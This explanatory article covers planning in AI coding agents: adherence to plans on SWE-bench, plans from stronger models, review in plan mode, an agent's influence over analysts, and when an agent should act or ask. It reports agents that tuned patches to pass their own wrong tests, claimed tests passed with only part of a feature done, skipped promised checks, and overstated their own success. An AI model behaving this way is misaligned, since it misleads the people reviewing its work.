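- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that appear at least once in the run.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that were either planned or performed. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

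The overall score is the cube root of their product:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

In one run, the agent started reproducing the bug at step 1, navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. It covered all four phases and added none, so coverage and fidelity were both 1. Only reproducing, patching and validating came in the planned sequence, so order was 3/4 and the overall score was about 0.91. In another run, the agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without writing a test. Coverage and order were both 1/2, for an overall score of about 0.63. Neither run solved its issue, so an agent can score high and still fail.

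With the standard plan, average compliance ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the model and on whether it solved the issue. Oota and colleagues found much weaker adherence on the same benchmark, but they looked for the specific steps in each agent's own plan. Liu and colleagues counted four broad phases, and almost any competent repair will include some of them.

A high score doesn't prove that the plan caused the behaviour either. With no plan in its instructions, Devstral-small still usually navigated, reproduced the bug, patched the code and validated the result, apparently because it had learned this routine in training. GPT-5 mini also followed much of the routine, though it often skipped reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched.

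Closer compliance with the plan did not always go with success. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in solved runs than in failed ones, but DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relationship. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones. It often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was also more likely to fail. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance to detect when a run is going wrong rather than trying to maximise it.

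### Missing plans, poor plans and reminders

With the standard plan, Devstral-small solved 64.8 percent of issues in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini 56.3 percent, DeepSeek-R1 39.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3 38.4 percent. All four did worse without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose default behavior already resembled the plan, and larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1. Most of the issues that agents solved only with the plan were medium difficulty.

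To test poor plans, the researchers deleted one phase at a time. Overall, agents performed worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Removing the whole plan only slightly reduced the success of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, but removing just the reproduction phase reduced it noticeably. Both models also reproduced bugs less consistently with that incomplete plan than with no plan. Leaving a step out of a plan can therefore make an agent less likely to take that step than if it had no plan.

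Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on validation to catch and correct bad patches. The change hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation.

DeepSeek-R1's results need more caution. Under the plan without reproduction, R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues, and the harness eventually ended many of those runs. The same fault appeared on 413 issues when the researchers only added a final step to summarise the changes, an addition that barely affected the other models. R1's sharp decline therefore seems to be due more to its reaction to altered instructions than to the quality of the plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small provide stronger evidence for the finding about poor plans.

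A sensible-looking plan can also make an agent fail. Without a plan, each model solved 11 to 34 issues that it had failed with the standard plan. Much of this was chance, and only 4 to 16 of those issues per model remained after the researchers repeated the standard runs and kept only issues with consistent results. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a test that reproduced the bug incorrectly, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers also suspect that the solutions were in some models' training data, which would make skipping the test look safer than it is.

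Adding good practices to the plan didn't reliably help. One version had the agent run the project's existing tests before navigating the code and again after validating. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests and changed little, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output led it to repair the test environment instead of looking for the bug. Another version had the agent reproduce the bug after writing the patch. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and its success rate fell moderately. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 issues instead of 191, but the gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for random variation.

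Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. But compliance with the plan's four phases rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so it can't explain the whole improvement. Repeating an existing plan also takes less compute and is less disruptive than writing a new one at every step. Such constant replanning lowered scores in the game experiments by Paglieri and colleagues.

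### Who should write the plan

If a poor plan can do harm, a better planner should help. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. They connected it to Claude Code in place of Anthropic's models and varied only the source of the plan. A model first explored the code and wrote a short repair plan without editing anything, and then the 30B model carried out the plan.

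The 30B model solved 42.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified with no plan and 48.2 percent with its own plan. With plans from a Qwen model sixteen times its size, it solved 49.2 percent. With plans from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 54.2 or 56.0 percent, depending on a model-selection setting. With plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 57.8 percent, 15 percentage points more than with no plan.

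The planning phase supplied exploration of the code as well as a sequence of steps, though Thangarajah and colleagues credit the whole gain to the quality of the plans. The planner had up to 500 turns to explore, while the repair phase was limited to 100 in every condition. By the end of its exploration, Sonnet may have found the faulty function and worked out the fix, leaving the smaller model only to enter it. The paper reports only solved issues, so it can't show whether paying for that exploration is better value than having Sonnet do the whole repair.

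*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested written plans without any exploration. One model read a programming problem and wrote a numbered plan containing no code. A second model, the coder, received the problem and the plan and wrote the program in a single response, with no chance to run tests or correct mistakes. The researchers switched off the models' optional thinking modes, so most of the explicit reasoning had to be in the plan. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and the researchers averaged the results.

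The table shows the share of 175 problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 46.9% | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

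Most of these models gained little from writing their own plans, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did considerably worse. Plans written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped every other model in the table and doubled the smallest model's score. These gains are probably larger than plans would bring in ordinary programming, because much of the difficulty in a contest problem is finding the right algorithm, and a plan that names it and lists the edge cases leaves much less to work out. The gains were smaller on the study's second test, Code2Bench, in which models write individual functions. There, GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised Qwen3 4B's score from 24.9 to 34.6 percent.

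Strong coders solved fewer contest problems when they worked from weak plans. Qwen3.8 27B solved 58.3 percent of the problems alone but 50.9 percent with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 65.7 to 60.0 percent with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A coder that would have found a good approach may follow a worse one because it is in the plan. On Code2Bench, the plans made almost no difference for either pairing.

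These results support paying for a strong model to write the plan and using a cheaper one to write the code. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 27B solved 71.1 percent of the contest problems, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did when it wrote both the plan and the code. It is less clear whether the saving carries over to agents, because they must also search files, interpret test failures and recover from surprises, which can't be done in a plan written beforehand.

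A weaker model sometimes writes better plans for a given coder than a stronger one does. Sonnet's plans produced better results than Opus's, although Opus was more capable overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have left out details that a 30B model needed, or that Sonnet's style suited Claude Code better, but they tested neither explanation. Wang and colleagues found only limited signs that the best planner depends on the coder. When they compared models of similar strength, the same planner was usually best for every coder. But Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest coders, did slightly better on both tests with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with those from GPT-5.6 Sol.

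### Telling stronger models to plan first

The simplest way to get a plan is to ask for one in the prompt. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three GPT models on programs that grow in stages. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with its earlier code but not the earlier conversation. It must extend that code to meet a new specification, without seeing the tests.

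The basic prompt told the agent only to solve the specification, while the plan-first prompt told it to plan before coding. Each cell gives the basic prompt's result, then the plan-first result. The first column counts checkpoints where the code passed every test, including tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. The second counts checkpoints where the code passed the tests for behaviour stated explicitly in the new specification. "Concentrated complexity" is the share of the program's complexity found in overly complicated functions, so lower is better.

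| Model | All tests passed | Core tests passed | Concentrated complexity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 8.2% | 60.7% → 62.2% | 0.64 → 0.55 | $0.66 → $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% → 9.7% | 62.8% → 63.3% | 0.51 → 0.39 | $0.72 → $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% → 8.2% | 66.8% → 67.3% | 0.49 → 0.29 | $1.51 → $1.61 |

All three models passed every test at fewer checkpoints when they planned first. GPT 5.5 fell the most, from 29 checkpoints to 16. That drop overstates the number of separate failures, because a fault introduced at one checkpoint can make the agent fail the carried-over tests at all the later ones. Planning first also cost more, but the models did slightly better on the core tests and wrote better-organised code.

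Planning may not have caused the drop, because the plan-first prompt also told agents to write a simple solution first, refactor it, and follow a list of style rules. Another prompt in the same experiment had similar style rules but no instruction to plan, and GPT 5.5's share fell almost as far with it, to 9.2 percent. Refactoring and tidying may have broken behaviour that the hidden tests checked. With GPT 5.3 Codex, however, the style prompt left the share unchanged at 11.2 percent, so the extra instructions in the plan-first prompt must have had some effect.

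Models given the basic prompt could still plan. The GPT models ran at high reasoning effort in Codex, which has a built-in tool for updating a task plan. The experiment therefore shows that adding an instruction to plan did not reliably raise success for models that could already plan, but it doesn't show how they would have done without planning.

### Why the results differ

Model strength explains part of the disagreement, but parameter count is a poor guide to strength. Nemotron-3 30B gained 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified from its own plans, and Qwen's 30B model gained 5.4. Nemotron had more failures for a plan to correct, because without one it usually abandoned the task after a few turns, while Qwen already solved 42.8 percent of issues. The planning methods and harnesses also differed, so the two gains are not strictly comparable.

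A plan from a stronger model can contain a diagnosis that the weaker model would have missed. A plan that a model writes for itself can carry over its own misunderstandings, though it can still help by making the model explore before it edits or by keeping it on task. This difference may be why Thangarajah and colleagues measured a much larger gain from Sonnet's plans than from the 30B model's own.

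Whether a written plan helps also depends on how the model was trained. Thangarajah and colleagues collected 576 successful runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, used Claude Code to plan and then repair an issue. They trained one copy of the 30B model on the planning phases alone and another on both phases. The copy trained only on planning solved 53.8 percent of issues without writing a plan, 11 points more than before training, and 53.2 percent with one. The copy trained on both phases solved 52.8 percent without a plan and 55.8 percent with one.

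A model seems to benefit more from a written plan if it has practised carrying plans out, as in the Crafter experiments by Paglieri and colleagues. The coding result is less certain because the training runs also exposed the model to successful software repairs in general. Thangarajah and colleagues did not train a copy on the repairs alone, which would have helped to separate the effect of seeing repairs from the effect of practising with plans.

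Planning habits tied to one harness may not transfer to another. Before training, the 30B model's own plans added 5.4 points in Claude Code but only 1.4 in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent, two other coding harnesses. The two smaller gains are seven and nine extra repairs out of 500 issues, so they could be due to chance. After the model was trained on both phases in Claude Code, its own plans added 1.8 points in OpenCode and 3.2 in mini-swe-agent.

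The effect of task length is harder to isolate. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the coder used the plan immediately, so the plan had no time to fade or go out of date. An agent repairing real software may take dozens of steps after reading its plan. Liu and colleagues repeated their tests on 31 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro and found that compliance fell by an average of 13 percent. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching, and often never reached validation. Those issues were also less likely to have appeared in the models' training data, so unfamiliarity may have contributed as much as length.

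Reminders can keep a plan in view during one long task, but they can't supply requirements that nobody knew when the agent wrote the plan. In one SlopCodeBench problem, the agent builds a tool to search Python code, and later specifications require it to support JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. If the first version ties the search logic to Python, the agent may have to rewrite much of that logic, even if it followed its plan closely.

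## Reviewing the plan before work begins

A plan can be worth writing even if it doesn't help the model, because a person can read it and correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work. In *Day 17｜讓 Claude Code 先幫我規劃，再開始寫 Code*, the developer tingray (2026) asked Claude Code to plan a search function for a website's articles. The agent proposed adding a keyword option to the existing address that lists articles, instead of creating a separate one for searches. Either design would work, and the developer could have switched to the other with one sentence at that point, but switching after the code was written would have meant rewriting it and its tests.

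Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, describes a plan with a more serious fault. Claude Code proposed storing a user's list of categories in an app's settings, the obvious place. Leth asked what would happen to someone with two devices. The settings didn't sync, so the list had to move into the app's main data model. Leth didn't know the programming framework, but experience building apps that sync was enough to prompt the question. In its economic research on Claude Code, Anthropic similarly found that expertise in the subject of the work, rather than coding skill, helped people use the agent well, and that subject experts recovered more easily from misunderstandings.

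### How plan mode works

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, another coding tool, all have a plan mode. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The agent investigates. If the request is for a new part of an app's interface, it reads related files to see where the part belongs and how its neighbours are built, and runs commands to trace how data reaches the interface.
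2. It proposes a plan that names the files it intends to change and explains how.
3. The developer accepts the plan or asks for changes, and the agent revises it. Some tools also let the developer edit the plan directly.
4. The agent carries out the accepted plan.

In Claude Code, a user can press Shift+Tab to switch to plan mode, where the agent can read files without asking while it investigates. If an automated reviewer is available, the agent can also run commands the reviewer has approved, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In recent versions, terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, where the automated reviewer checks actions instead of the user, so someone who wants to see a plan first has to change modes or ask for one.

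An ordinary request can be enough to get a plan before work begins. tingray got the search plan by asking the agent to analyse the project and propose an implementation, and the agent asked for agreement before it wrote any code. The best argument for a separate plan mode is that it blocks edits, although Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, declares the mode dead and points out that it does nothing else. The harness enforces that block even if the instruction to wait is lost. As timwei (2026) points out in *Claude code 新手篇 8*, "don't start yet" is only a sentence in the conversation, and it can disappear when the harness summarises older messages.

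Other developers have given up plan mode because they stopped reading the plans properly. In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる*, 竹内 (2026), a developer at the Japanese company FIXER, describes approving long, plausible plans without much thought. The plans followed no fixed standard, so the approach changed from one feature to the next, and a capable model built these inconsistencies into the code and rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere. The developer switched to a method in which the agent questions the user about the design step by step and records each decision. Review still comes before implementation, but the user has to answer questions instead of approving a finished document.

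### When to skip the plan

Anthropic's documentation recommends plan mode for exploring a codebase before changing it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, who had worked out similar rules. The practitioners often sent small changes straight to the agent, because planning could slow them down. They planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems, sensitive components and work that depended on other teams. One had tried working without plans early on and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

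Reviewing a plan takes a person's time as well as the model's, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough wasted work. If a review takes eight minutes and a misunderstanding would take an hour to repair, reviewing saves time overall when it catches such a misunderstanding in more than about one task in seven. Reviews of corrections to an error message's wording will rarely meet that threshold, but reviews of changes to how an app stores its data easily could, particularly if users would already have data in the wrong place by the time anyone noticed.

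### Rejected plans and rejected commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its permission prompts, each of which asks them to approve one action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since a task may involve only one plan but dozens of prompts.

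The two rates would probably differ even if people read both with equal care. Anthropic itself says that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, which people should approve. A plan also contains many choices, and one bad choice is reason enough to send it back. If a reviewer objected to 3 percent of individual choices, independently of one another, a plan with 16 choices would draw at least one objection about 39 percent of the time:

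1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39

Some rejections may also be requests for small revisions. People who choose plan mode have decided to review something, unlike people interrupted by a permission prompt, who may only want to get on with their work.

Rejection rates differ between products too. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, an earlier system that required engineers to approve a plan listing the files to change, and its users approved 82 percent of the plans. None of these figures measures how many bad plans people approve. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in plans and count how many people noticed. Anthropic's article reports a test of this kind for single commands but not for plans.

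The interviews suggest that many people read plans quickly. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed them, limited their reading time or simply approved them. One gave each plan under five minutes and saved the close reading for the finished code. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the result. That can be a sensible use of time, but it sometimes caused problems. One practitioner said reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

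### An experiment with more reviewable plans

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to review. Ordinary plan modes usually present the plan as a long message, and a reviewer who objects to one line has to explain in chat which line they mean. Waypoint saves the plan as a file and displays it in the code editor. The reviewer can comment on any passage, edit the text, reject an assumption or add a test that the work must pass. The agent then revises the plan, and it starts work only after the reviewer accepts a version. Assumptions count as accepted unless the reviewer rejects them, because requiring people to confirm each one would encourage them to click through.

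Sixteen developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a recoverable delete, and the other let users arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with an ordinary plan mode. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human intervention.

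| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Reviewers' requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| … asking for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| … correcting or adding required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| … about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Reviewers' commitments carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average number of test cases the agent added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
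| Average implementation time | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average implementation cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

A commitment here is a reviewer's request that reached the accepted plan and that the researchers could check against the finished work. Under ordinary plan mode, most broken commitments involved tests or final checks that the agent never ran. Waypoint's instructions for carrying out plans require the agent to record evidence for each check, and this may explain the difference as much as the review itself does.

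All 32 implementations passed every test of the features' required behaviour, as did 16 that the researchers ran without a plan. The plans didn't improve the test results, but reviewers still used them to get what they wanted. One asked for deleted bookmarks to stay recoverable for 30 days and for the app to show the days remaining, and the agent built it. The tests also missed a lot. In one run under ordinary plan mode, the agent passed them all after finishing only the server side of the feature. Someone comparing the result with the plan would have noticed that the web and mobile changes were missing.

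Waypoint's effect on understanding is less clear. Fifteen of the 16 developers said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, but they scored no better on a short quiz. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). A well-organised plan may therefore make people more confident without making them better judges of it. However, the quiz had only three questions, two of them about the codebase rather than the plan, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

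Waypoint more than doubled the review time, though that time includes the agent's revisions. An 18-minute review would have to prevent an hour of repairs in about three tasks out of ten to save time. The developers seemed to see this trade-off, and 14 of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes. One developer said they would use it for a new feature but go back to the faster mode for a small bug fix.

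The study compared whole workflows, so it can't show which part of Waypoint helped. The researchers were testing their own system, most of the participants had five or fewer years of professional experience, and both features belonged to one unfamiliar app. Even with researchers recording them, the developers made no substantive request in seven of the 32 sessions.

### Whether reviewers make up their own minds

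Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says that people who work with an agent usually assume they still make the important decisions. A randomised trial by the company suggests that they often adopt the agent's view instead. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or closing it.

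*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions the analysts had to make, each with two defensible answers. They had to decide whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms, whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and whether to give large producers more weight. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that answer, and the analysts didn't know it had an assigned preference.

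The analysts chose the agent's side in 86 percent of these decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The agent's separately assigned preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but if it holds up, someone who reviews only an agent's conclusion may miss most of the agent's influence on it.

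Few of the analysts' explanations acknowledged that influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Some may have been persuaded, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to separate persuasion from going along with the agent. However, KIberblick reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 percent of decisions.

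The trial has several limits. It used only one task, with synthetic data, and the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly only after 17 participants had started. Both answers to every question were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial did not measure how often people catch a bad proposal. The analysts also worked with the agent for about an hour rather than reviewing a written plan.

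An ordinary agent may still have a similar influence, because models have preferences that nobody assigned. In a test with no assigned preferences, the agent picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. A plan normally presents one option for each choice, with reasons, before the reviewer has thought about the alternatives. A reviewer who looks only for errors won't object to a defensible choice, even if they would have made a different one.

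Working with the agent also had benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The report does not say that the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent could improve the parts of an analysis that have a right answer while also deciding the parts that are a matter of judgment.

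Expertise may help more with errors than with judgment calls, because an expert can recognise an invalid solution, but expertise alone doesn't settle a choice between two sound methods. In the trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even when this meant finishing less of the test. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions.

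### What makes a plan reviewable

Leth complains that in Claude Code's plans, a careful decision reads the same as an arbitrary default. A reviewable plan distinguishes the two. In Waypoint's format, the agent must give the source of each important assumption, such as a project file or a named document. If it has no source, it must either plan a test of the assumption or explain what would happen if the assumption were false. The agent also states what the plan excludes, what it couldn't inspect, which alternatives it rejected, and how to tell whether the work succeeded.

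The table applies these ideas to the "clean up old branches" request from Anthropic's incident log, with invented details. Waypoint's agents can flag high-stakes work, such as changing a security boundary, and the plan in the table also marks the step that is hard to undo.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | Delete 14 old branches from your machine. Their names are listed below the plan. |
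| Out of scope | The main branch, and any branch with work that is not yet in main. |
| Checked | The local and remote branch lists, the date of each branch's last change, and whether its work is in main. |
| Could not check | Whether colleagues still use the copies on the server. |
| Assumption 1 | "Old" means already merged into main and unchanged for 90 days. This is a guess. If it is wrong, the list of 14 is wrong. |
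| Assumption 2 | "Branches" means only those on your machine. This is a guess. If it is wrong, the server copies will remain, and you can delete them later. |
| Decision | Delete branches by exact name. Rejected alternative: a name pattern, which could match branches that are not on the list. |
| Step 1 | Save the name and latest commit of each branch to a file. This changes no branches. |
| Step 2 | Delete the 14 local branches with `git branch -d`. You can recreate them from the saved file. |
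| Step 3: HARD TO UNDO | Delete the server copies. Accepting this plan does not authorise this step. It needs separate approval after you have asked the colleagues who use them. |
| Test of success | The 14 branches are gone from your machine and every other local branch is still there. Without approval for step 3, the agent has changed nothing on the server. |

A user could review this plan in under a minute by focusing on the two guesses, which are the parts most likely to be wrong. Deciding what "old" means before reading the agent's answer would be even better. KIberblick recommends that users write down their own preference before prompting the agent, so that its suggestion isn't their starting point, and ask for the best argument against whatever it proposes. Turner suggests adding a standing instruction to the agent's project rules file that tells it to state its choices and explain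 why a competent analyst might choose differently.

The row on what the agent couldn't check is there because a plan can look complete when important information is missing. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had received a plan that a network restriction made impossible to carry out. The restriction was described in another team's wiki, but the agent had not found it. Another practitioner said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". For example, the agent can't learn from the branch lists that a colleague means to return to a branch next week, but the user can ask the colleague.

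Acceptance should cover only the plan the user read. Agents don't always follow their plans, and circumstances can change before they act. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for renewed approval when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. If the agent found a fifteenth old branch while carrying out step 2, it would have to leave that branch alone or ask again.

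## Acting, checking or asking when the agent is unsure

Even after a user accepts a plan, the agent will meet questions the plan left open. It can act on its best guess, check for itself or ask the user. The best choice depends partly on the kind of uncertainty. The table separates three kinds, with the request to clean up old branches as the example.

| The agent is unsure about | Example | Remedy |
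|---|---|---|
| A fact about the environment | Is this branch's work already in main? | Look: list the branches that have been merged. |
| The effect of an action | Which branches will this name pattern match? | Try it harmlessly: print the matching names without deleting anything. |
| The user's wishes | Does "branches" include the copies on the server? | Ask the user. |

Listing merged branches takes about a second and changes nothing, so the agent has little reason to guess which branches are merged or to ask the user. Checking is less reliable when the source is noisy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident.

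A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git push --dry-run` shows what a push would change on the server. Sending an email has no equivalent, so the agent would have to test with something harmless, such as a message to the user's own address.

More planning won't resolve any of these uncertainties unless the agent already has access to the necessary information. For example, reasoning about the words "clean up old branches" won't show whether the user meant branches on the server. But planning can reveal that information is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on office tasks with missing information, and the agents told to make an explicit plan asked the most questions.

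Some facts about the environment also can't be found with any tool. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispatcher who asks for delivery routes and forgets to mention that one driver must be back by 10:00. If the records don't contain that fact, the agent can learn it only by asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when software should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it left the person alone, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

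Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Each option has one utility if the user wants the action and another if not, and its expected utility (EU) is the weighted average:

EU(option) = *p* · *u*(option, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(option, unwanted)

The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The line for acting is the steepest, because acting gains the most when the user wants the action and loses the most when they don't. The agent should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of *p*, so the thresholds between doing nothing, asking and acting are the points where the lines cross.

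Take the deletion of a branch on the server, with invented values. A wanted deletion is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 190, doing nothing is worth 0 and a question costs 1. If the user answers correctly and the agent then does as they say, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = 10*p* − 190(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 190

EU(ask) = 10*p* − 1

EU(nothing) = 0

Asking beats doing nothing when 10*p* − 1 > 0, or *p* > 0.10. Acting beats asking when 200*p* − 190 > 10*p* − 1, or *p* > 189/190 (about 0.995). The agent should ask when *p* is between those values. An agent that is 95 percent sure would gain an average of 0 by deleting the branch and 8.5 by asking first.

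Now suppose the mistake reduces utility by only 2, because the user can easily restore the branch. The expected utility of acting becomes 12*p* − 2, which exceeds that of asking when *p* is above 0.50. The agent should still ask when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.50, but above that it should act.

In both cases, acting is better than asking when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its penalty is less than the penalty for asking. A higher penalty for interrupting the user therefore changes the decision mainly when mistakes are minor. If the user is in a meeting and the penalty for asking is 2, asking is never the best choice when the penalty for a mistake is also 2, and the agent should act whenever *p* is above one in six. When the penalty for a mistake is 190, the agent should still ask if *p* is between 0.20 and about 0.99.

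The calculation assumes that one answer resolves the uncertainty. If only six in ten answers did, the threshold for asking would rise from 0.10 to about 0.17.

LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out a specific time from a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A coding agent could similarly delete the branches it is sure about and list the others.

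### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Horvitz's rule compares *p* with a threshold, so a wrong *p* can lead to the wrong choice. An agent's confidence is calibrated if the agent is right in a fraction *p* of the cases where it reports confidence *p*. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every request and is right on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which requests to ask about.

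Agents tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had three models estimate the success of finished attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73 percent, but its actual success rate was 35 percent. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The models were judging finished code rather than what a user wants, but errors this large would make the rule useless for high-stakes actions.

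Suppose an agent reports 0.998 confidence in a set of deletions but is right about only 90 percent of them. If the penalty for a mistake is 190, the agent acts under the rule and loses 10 on average, whereas asking would have gained 8. If the penalty is 2, the overconfidence does no harm, because acting is also the best choice at 0.90.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high but still helped to separate successes from failures. A developer could therefore record how often an agent is right at each level of stated confidence and use those records to correct the agent's estimates. Checking a threshold of 0.995 this way would take many records, since 200 cases at that level should contain only one mistake.

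### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often an agent goes wrong even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, an early system for robots that took instructions from a language model. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect example situations, 400 in their experiments, and label the correct next step in each.
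2. In each situation, the model proposes four possible steps, to which the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. The situation's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, so a high score means that the model thought the correct step unlikely.
3. They sort the scores and pick a cutoff, *q*. For a success rate of 85 percent with 400 examples, the basic method picks the 341st lowest score.
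4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

In one of their examples, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both are above 0.20 (1 − 0.80), so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

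If ε is the error rate the user will accept, the method guarantees that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee assumes that the new situation is drawn independently from the same distribution as the examples. Its score is then equally likely to fall at any rank among the 401, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st lowest is at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff so that they could rely on a single set of examples. They also extended the method to multi-step tasks by scoring each sequence by its least confident correct step.

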